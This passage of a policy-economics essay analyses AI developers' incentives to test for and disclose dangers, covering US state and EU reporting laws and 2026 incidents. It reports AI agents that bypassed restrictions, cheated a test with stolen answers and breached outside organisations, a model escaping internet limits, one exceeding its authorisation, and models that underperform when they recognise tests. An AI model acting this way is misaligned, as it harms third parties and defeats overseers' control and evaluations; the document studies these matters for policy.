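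Fines in this model change the regulator's behaviour as well as the firm's. The regulator cares about consumers, counts fines as money for consumers and ignores the firm's profit. If the product is probably worth having, the regulator investigates too much, since proof of harm brings in a fine and it disregards the profit lost. If the product is probably too harmful, it investigates too little unless the fine takes the firm's whole profit.

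The law can correct this by jointly adjusting the fines, the regulator's budget and its power to ban a product without proof. But whenever these adjustments make the regulator act efficiently, the firm stops looking for harm. A product that is probably worth having stays on sale while its harm is unknown, so evidence could only bring the firm a fine. If the product is probably too harmful, the regulator will ban it unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm could show this, but the fine would then take everything it earned.

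The firm will test only if the law leaves it some profit when it does. Figueroa and colleagues show that this is possible only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers. The regulator then needs the power to ban a product without proof, along with lower fines and a budget that differs from the efficient level.

In one numerical example, a product is worth 2 in total, half of which is profit. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources looking for harm. But under the best available law it spends nothing, because the loss from distorting the regulator's decisions to encourage research would exceed the value of that research. If the expected harm is 1.65, the firm spends 38% under the best law.

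A firm without competitors spends more on this research than a firm racing a rival. In one example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources on it, which gives a 47.5% chance of discovering the harm. When two firms compete and luck plays a moderate part in who wins, each spends 18%, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 33%. If luck matters more, each spends 31% and the chance rises to 52%. So dominance encourages testing here, as it does in Polinsky and Shavell, but two competing firms are sometimes more likely than a monopolist to discover the harm, even though each spends less.

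The model assumes that whatever the firm finds becomes public, so it explains why a firm might not test but doesn't address whether it would report what it found. Figueroa and colleagues expect that a regulator would be more cautious if firms could hide findings, which might make firms test either less or more.

### Firms accused of stopping research

It is difficult to prove that a company avoided research for fear of what it would find, because a missing study leaves no results and companies usually have other reasons for stopping research. US liability law does give manufacturers a motive, since a company pays little while it is ignorant of a slow-acting hazard and may pay enormous sums once it knows. Safety tests are scarce for many products, which fits this explanation, but they would also be scarce if firms simply wanted to save money.

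The tobacco industry provides the strongest evidence. In 1984, Philip Morris closed a laboratory where Victor DeNoble had been studying the effects of nicotine on rats. Ten years later, he told Congress that the company feared the work might hurt it in court. This was one former employee's account, but in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found after a long trial that the major cigarette companies had suppressed research as part of a fraud on the public. The companies denied wrongdoing and appealed, but an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

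The claims about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are more recent and less settled. School districts suing Meta and other social media companies made them in a court filing that became public in November 2025. The claims concern Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 to measure what happened when people stopped using its services. According to the filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the study and kept the results to itself. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

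The filing, which presents only one side's case, alleges that Meta kept its first results quiet and cancelled later work. Keeping the results quiet would be concealment, but cancelling the work would be avoidance only if Meta stopped because of what it might learn. A flawed method would be a legitimate reason to stop.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that, after a leak of internal studies embarrassed the company, its lawyers had blocked or reshaped research on children's safety in virtual reality to limit legal risk. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality business since 2022, including some on young people's safety.

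Neither the tobacco companies nor Meta appears to have been avoiding a duty to report to a safety regulator. They had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which can discourage research in the same way. A company can also cut safety research because it wants the staff for something else. Figueroa and colleagues mention that Meta disbanded its "Responsible AI" team and moved the members to product development. This fits their model of competing uses for scarce resources at least as well as it fits a fear of bad news.

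## What AI developers must report and what they have reported

Unlike the tobacco companies, developers of the largest AI models must report some dangers to a regulator, under recent laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

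These laws mainly cover incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. They require much less reporting of dangerous capabilities that a developer finds in testing before anyone has misused them.

### The duty to report an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

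The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their providers since August 2026. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail to the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
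|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
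| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information |
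| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has a shorter deadline. The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

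The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

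A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights would not be reportable if nobody was hurt.

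The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

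The states differ on when the deadline starts. In California, it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the law doesn't specify how certain the developer must be. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the second test, so a developer there can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that an incident occurred, as a carmaker can with a defect.

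The three state laws, unlike the Consumer Product Safety Commission, do not presume that a firm knows what a diligent inquiry would have found. A developer that monitors its models poorly may therefore discover an incident late and still report it on time.

Another gap is that every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but each state's Attorney General can seek these fines only from *large* developers, those whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

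An initial report can also be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. The forms in California and New York include fields for the same information and for whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The public will see only anonymised totals in annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

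### The duty to report what a test finds

None of the three states requires a developer to tell the authorities as soon as a test reveals a dangerous capability. The authorities or the public learn of such findings mainly from documents that are due at other times.

The most important required disclosure is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

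The duty to produce a transparency report begins when a developer releases a model to outsiders, and giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as release. A developer that finds a dangerous capability months before launch can therefore keep the finding to itself until then. If it never releases the model, it never has to produce the report.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. These summaries cover unreleased models, but only the risk from the developer's own use, so a finding that criminals could misuse a model if it were released might well fall outside them.

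The word "any" in the statute creates a further problem, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty that depends on a risk assessment gives companies a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law sets minimum standards for it. Economists found the same problem with duties to report product risks.

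A developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for them. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework does not start until 2028.

All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that has found a danger would therefore risk breaking the law by announcing that its model is harmless, though it may be able to say nothing.

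California and Illinois protect AI developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not have caused an incident, so a worried engineer can report a test result that the company has no duty to report. New York's act has no section on whistle-blowers.

Two provisions could reveal more findings. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the published documents, and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether the model is safe. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the companion to the Senate bill,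 lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including more information after an incident. The office could conceivably use this power to request test results.

European law comes closer to a duty to report capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the condition for systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code also promise to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, evaluations and safeguards around the time of its release. The regulator thus gets much more than a published summary, but still gets most of it when a model is released.

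### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested the American definition. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the breach came from its own agents, which had been running on two of its models, one unreleased, in an internal test of hacking ability.

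Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, analyse the three state laws and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose this under them. Only California's law was in force that July.

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which leaves only the clause on deception. Arnold and Llerena take its elements in turn:

- *Deception of the developer.* The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
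- *Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.* This element is arguably present. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, planned for an attack on a real company.
- *A materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest element to show, because the financial harm was limited and the event was far removed from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

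California could make a reasonable case on the last element. The statute's list of routes to catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and the breach involved both. The test is also whether the event demonstrates an increased *risk*, so the small scale of the damage need not be decisive. Still, the wording is loose enough for a developer's lawyers to defend a decision not to report.

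The wording also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely before it knows if it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need incident reports to help answer such questions.

One proposal would have developers report events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety measures. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but so could events that involve neither. Developers would also report regularly on unreleased models, since they often use their most capable models internally first. Agencies would have the power to investigate.

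To reduce the burden of reporting, under one proposal a developer could file a simple notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the emergency. Companies might also combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that look hardest for problems aren't put at a disadvantage.

A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. California and Illinois expressly let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing provisions don't mention the summaries on internal use. New York's office may pass on both. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the summaries, which may contain the information most relevant to national security.

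OpenAI's voluntary account contained more than California's form would have required, but it left out details that outside experts wanted, such as how well OpenAI had secured the test and how quickly it warned those affected. Reports to California's office are confidential, so OpenAI could also have filed one without the public knowing.

### The record in 2026

The table lists incidents that had become public by early October 2026. Where it is unclear when a developer learned of an event, the table gives the latest possible date.

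| Event | Developer | When the developer knew | Who told whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: breaches of three outside organisations | Anthropic | By 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| May: an incident involving Google | Google | By September | The press reported it, and Google confirmed it in September |
| 18 June: access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | OpenAI | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
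| 11–13 July: breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents on 21 July |
| Summer: probing of US government websites | OpenAI | By 25 September | OpenAI told the public by 25 September |
| 20 September: a model in training got past its internet restrictions | OpenAI | By 25 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |

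The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported the probing of government websites, and the Press Trust of India reported the event of 20 September. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

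OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering that role, within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. But it made the discovery four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, so the usual assumption that a firm learns of a danger before anyone else was wrong in this case.

OpenAI was slower at both stages in the Medicare case. It learned of the event between six and eleven weeks after it happened, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. If a 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it discovered the event on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline in any case. No American state law required it to tell a foreign government, and the event might not have counted as a critical safety incident.

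The public learned of the earliest Anthropic event at least three months after it happened. That interval includes the time Anthropic took to notice the event, so it can't be compared directly with a legal deadline. The same is true of the interval for Google's event in May, which became public only after the press reported it.

The table includes only incidents that became public. OpenAI has the most entries, but the table doesn't show whether the company had more incidents, looked harder for them or disclosed more of what it found.

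### Capability findings that developers volunteered

Developers have also announced dangerous capabilities before they harmed anyone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

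The August statement was more voluntary than the September one. OpenAI made it 27 days before release, when no state law required the company to announce the finding to the public. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, so the September statement came at most two days before it would have had to publish something on the subject.

Anthropic made a comparable disclosure in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). It said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A system card, which is a developer's published account of a model and its tests, can serve as a transparency report under SB 53, so developers releasing a model must now publish some information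 that they once published by choice.

Developers still largely decide whether to report findings about models they don't release. SB 53 requires no transparency report for such models. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

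### Two proposals from 2024

Before the states passed these laws, researchers designed reporting systems that would cover capabilities as well as incidents. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of certain safety tests. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the three states later adopted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

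*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating dangerous AI capabilities much as cybersecurity researchers treat software flaws. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, so that the maker can repair it before criminals hear of it.

1. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports evidence of the capability.
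2. A *coordinator* inside the US government receives the report and decides whether it is important.
3. The coordinator passes important reports to *defenders*, mainly government agencies with responsibility for a particular risk, but also AI companies and others that can help.
4. The defenders prepare before the information becomes public.

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking. The government and the developer then use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Early warning is valuable here because holding back the model would not remove all of the danger, as recalling a faulty pedal might for a carmaker. A power grid would still be vulnerable to the next model with the same ability.

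O'Brien and colleagues identify four gaps in the system of the time. Methods for testing capabilities were weak, people who found a capability had reasons not to report it, the government was poorly placed to use the reports it received, and no one was clearly responsible for some risks, such as deception by models. The proposal addresses the last three gaps and assumes that testing will improve. This is a large assumption because a coordinator can pass on only what someone has found.

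O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts, many of whom complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers expect this vagueness to lead some companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, and others to report too little, for fear that a report would fall outside the law's protection.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, focus on who should receive which information. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models and what it plans to train next. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including evidence of dangerous capabilities and *near misses*, incidents that could have caused harm but did not. The American definition of a critical safety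 incident leaves out most near misses.

The two sorts of information are hard to separate. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new technique for making a model follow instructions safely, which is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. They also doubt that governments are ready to receive such reports. An agency would have to be independent, keep the reports secure, understand them and have the authority to act. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a "new 'muscle'" that governments must develop.

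To encourage participation, one proposal would give a developer access to other developers' safety information only if it contributes its own. A company with several close rivals could learn a lot from the exchange, but one far ahead of the others would probably learn less and have less reason to join, since its models would be the first to show most new dangers.

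## Whether the results hold for AI developers

The theory describes a firm that may have an adverse finding, could prove it, and would lose by disclosing it. These three conditions each fit AI developers less well than drug companies.

### A developer that has promised to test

Silence is more suspicious when *p*, the chance that the firm has a finding, is close to 1. AI developers have raised *p* by announcing what they test for. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If a framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release, outsiders know at the release that the developer has a result, and a model report that omits the subject looks suspicious.

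This pressure applies only to the dangers named in a framework, and mainly at the time of a release. The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a delay before outsiders can observe what a firm's internal AI models can do. During that delay, a regulator may not know that a model exists, let alone that someone has tested it.

A developer can also believably claim that it didn't know about a problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system has been deployed. Four days after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken in.

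An omission is less suspicious when every developer makes it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so regulators can infer little about any one developer from that omission.

Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies will therefore tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them. If an engineer raises a concern only in conversation, the developer learns of it, but an investigator will find little evidence that it did.

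### Danger is easier to prove than safety

Unraveling starts with the firm that has the best news, because it can prove that its product is safe. An AI developer is in nearly the opposite position, since it can show that a model broke into a test server but can't prove that no prompt would ever get the model to help with a weapon. For this reason, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on AI systems' capabilities.

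Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a model lacks some dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, a test reveals it 60% of the time, so a clean result raises the regulator's probability to 0.91. Now suppose the model recognises half of these tests as tests and underperforms in them. The test then reveals the capability only 30% of the time, and a clean result should raise the probability only to 0.85. This is a real concern. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour.

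The developer also decides how thoroughly to test. If it runs a weak test that would reveal the capability 10% of the time, the regulator should respond to a clean result by believing with probability 0.82 that the model lacks the capability. A regulator that mistakes this test for the 60% test will put the probability at 0.91, even though the developer reported the result truthfully.

Outsiders could correct for this if they could see how the developer ran the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outsiders usually can't see this, and that the problem is worst for the most important claims. Researchers who publish an ordinary image-recognition result often release enough for others to repeat it, but a developer that reports that its model gives no worrying help with biological weapons almost never publishes the test procedure or explains its threshold for "worrying". Such a statement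 is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable evidence.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They chose it because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure now observable. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Even so, Anthropic redacted important sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant results.

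They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sort safety claims into three tiers:

- *Public.* The researchers release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and can make a claim of full strength.
- *Controlled.* Publication would create a serious risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The claim can be strong but must carry qualifications.
- *Restricted.* Nobody outside can see the material, as with a live test of help with weapons. The researchers may mention the result as background, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

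The controlled tier would let a developer with a good but sensitive result provide verifiable evidence without publishing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that if a laboratory can't satisfy even confidential review, that failure is itself information about the claim. This is the logic of unraveling, which works only if secrecy has no innocent explanation. Here it sometimes does, because some tests are too dangerous to share, and a developer with a bad result can give the same excuse. Reviewers would therefore check whether each claim belongs in its tier.

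The scheme would start with a pilot in which a confidential panel of five to seven members takes at most five papers per cycle. It would cover only papers that researchers submit to the conference, while developers usually justify a release in their own system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories want the legitimacy of peer review. But a developer could submit its strongest results to the conference and keep the awkward ones for a system card.

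### When a dangerous finding sells the model

A carmaker gains nothing from a sticking pedal, but an AI developer whose model can find flaws in well-defended software has both a danger to report and a product that many programmers will want. The same finding can alarm a regulator and impress customers, investors and possible recruits.

The advertising value works like a negative disclosure cost. In the uniform example with *p* at 0.5, a publicity benefit of 0.2 cuts the hidden share from 41% to 23%, as a concealment cost of 0.2 did. With a benefit of 0.5, the firm reports everything. If the benefit increases faster with the danger than the loss of confidence does, the usual pattern reverses, and the firm announces its most alarming findings and withholds the mild ones.

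A developer may overstate a danger. It can't forge verifiable evidence, but many announcements are matters of judgement, such as OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. That judgement may well have been accurate, but an outsider could not have told from the statement alone. Customers can check a model's ordinary abilities by using it, but not the abilities its safeguards block, so the most dangerous abilities are the easiest to exaggerate. Government testers who can use the model without its safeguards are the obvious people to check such claims.

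Unreliable or deceptive behaviour has no such appeal. A bank does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done, however clever the agent is. Customers and regulators would both see findings of this behaviour as adverse, so the ordinary theory of concealment should apply.

If the results hold, developers will announce dangerous capabilities early and prominently, especially near a launch. They will report unreliable behaviour later, in vaguer terms, or when somebody else is about to report it. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. OpenAI spoke about Astra's hacking ability 27 days before release, while the public learned from a newspaper that a later model had exceeded its authorisation. But OpenAI also disclosed within five days that a model in training had got past its internet restrictions, and Anthropic announced three breaches of its own.

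Such breaches are mixed news, since an agent that breaks out of a test is both capable and out of control. The comparison also covers only a few cases, and only ones that became public. A better study would compare what developers publish with what an auditor finds in their files, separately for capabilities and bad behaviour.

### A week of sales against the fine

Suppose that reporting a finding would cost a developer some sales and that detection would cost it the same sales plus a fine. If reporting has no other cost, the earlier condition simplifies, and the firm reports only if

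*d* ≥ gain from silence / (gain from silence + *F*).

In May 2026 Anthropic said its sales were running at over $47 billion a year, or about $0.9 billion a week. The table shows the chance of detection that would deter a developer of that size from hiding a finding to protect one week of sales.

| Fine | Where the figure comes from | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | The most California can impose per violation, and New York and Illinois for a first one | 99.9% |
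| $3 million | The most New York and Illinois can impose for a later violation | 99.7% |
| $1.41 billion | 3% of the annual rate of sales, as a stand-in for the European maximum | 39% |

The last row makes the European law look stronger than it is, because the law bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. If a fast-growing developer had a turnover of $10 billion in that year, the fine could not exceed $300 million, and the required probability of detection would be 75%. Silence may also protect more than a week of sales. If it protected three months of sales, the required probability would be 89% even with the $1.41 billion fine.

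These figures are only an illustration. Sales are not profit, many customers would wait a week, and a capability that impresses buyers might not reduce sales at all. Often there is no fine either, because no American state requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one.

The calculation also omits every loss besides the fine that a hidden finding could cause. Victims may sue, customers may leave, and employees may resign or talk. With a $1 million fine, these other losses would have to reach about $0.9 billion to deter silence if the chance of detection is one in two, and about $8 billion if it is one in ten. A developer might expect losses on that scale if it hid a danger that later killed people, but would be unlikely to expect them if it hid a bad test result that never led to harm.

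Employees also matter because they raise *d*, the chance of detection. A large test involves many people, and California and Illinois protect some of those who warn the authorities. The chance is lower for a result from an internal test, which no outsider witnesses, than for a breach of another company. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, so a developer can't expect such a breach to stay hidden.

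### Several sellers, each with its own secrets

No AI developer is a sole seller, so some of the earlier results do not apply to them. Most of the results, however, require only that the firm has private information.

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Firms can hide bad findings if they might have none | Private information |
| Reporting depends on the fine, the chance of detection and the profit at stake | Private information |
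| A search that finds nothing makes silence more profitable | Private information |
| A duty to report can discourage testing | Private information, and a firm that can choose not to test |
| No other seller's finding can contradict the firm | A sole source of information |
| The regulator tolerates more danger because the product has no substitute | A sole seller |
| The firm keeps the whole benefit of research into a type of product | A sole seller |

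The fifth row partly applies to AI. The regulator depends mainly on a developer for information about that developer's unreleased models, which is the second way a firm can count as dominant. A developer can therefore be dominant in this sense even if it has several competitors.

Rivals reduce this dependence more for capabilities than for bad behaviour. If one company's model can plan a cyberattack, another company will probably soon build one that can, and may announce it. Tests of a rival's model reveal much less about whether the developer's own model deceives its users. A developer therefore has two reasons to volunteer a capability finding that don't apply to a finding of deceptive behaviour. The capability finding can serve as advertising, and it would probably not stay secret for long.

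### Warnings between rivals

A developer that finds a danger can also warn its competitors, but they have a reason to doubt the warning, because the developer gains ground on them if they slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. A competitor might suspect that such an appeal was partly tactical.

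*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this suspicion. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The first result is that the laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting, because a laboratory that acts alone could lose its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring about joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. The second result is that a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more severe, can destroy trust in the evidence the two share.

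The earlier calculation about selected tests suggests why. An alarm is strong evidence of danger if the laboratory ran only one test, but it is almost no evidence if the laboratory ran ten and would have reported any alarm it found.

The paper concludes that warnings are most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This makes early warning difficult, because a rival far enough behind to have time to prepare is also the least able to check it.

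A believed report can have bad effects too, since it may tell a rival how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a given level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. Investment in safety slows it down, so

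performance = capability − safety.

The winner uses the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its investment in safety. If a disaster happens, both states get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus a number called *enmity*, so at an enmity of 0.9 the loser gets 0.1.

The chance of winning depends on the performance gap and on how *decisive* the race is. Low decisiveness represents research in which luck matters a lot. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20.

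If each state knows the other's capability, both cut corners to gain a small edge when their capabilities are close, but neither gains much by doing so when they are far apart. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's investment in safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives the leader a one-in-two chance of avoiding disaster, while a lead of 0.09 gives it a one-in-ten chance.

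Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their main numerical example, public knowledge stops being safer at a decisiveness of about 6. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when research is uncertain than when everyone can see the next step and the only question is who takes it first.

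One of their historical cases also bears on exaggerated claims. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The United States believed it was behind and quickly built its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An AI developer that overstates a dangerous capability to impress investors could speed up its rivals in the same way.

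The players in this model are states, and they don't choose whether their capabilities are unknown, private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure as a subject for later work. The model therefore helps to judge the consequences of a report but doesn't predict whether a developer will make one. In a summary of an earlier draft, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warned against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

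Other race models give different answers because their definitions of openness differ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models laboratories that all publish their capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, so each slows to the pace they would choose together. In the illustrative calibration, racing laboratories pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. A safety report that gave away no useful technique would not have this effect, because it would not remove any laboratory's lead.

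*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which the outcome depends on whether each can see that the other has stopped. Each firm continues as long as progress raises its future profits, in percentage terms, faster than the risk of disaster. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, though never earlier than a monopolist would have stopped. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to go first.

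In that model, a credible report that a company has paused could do more good than a report of what its AI can do. But a developer may keep a pause private, and outsiders can't easily confirm one.

A warning may not slow a race between developers even if everyone believes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a winner-takes-all race unless it leads to new liability rules or otherwise changes what the competitors stand to gain. A competitor that thinks it is safer than its rival may even speed up. Little data supports any of these race models, but they suggest that the regulator's response to a report matters at least as much as the report.

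### Reports that only officials see

Published evidence of a danger can help people who want to cause harm. For example, attackers can learn where to look from a report that a model found a way into a type of power-grid computer. The Singapore Consensus notes that even the methods for drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

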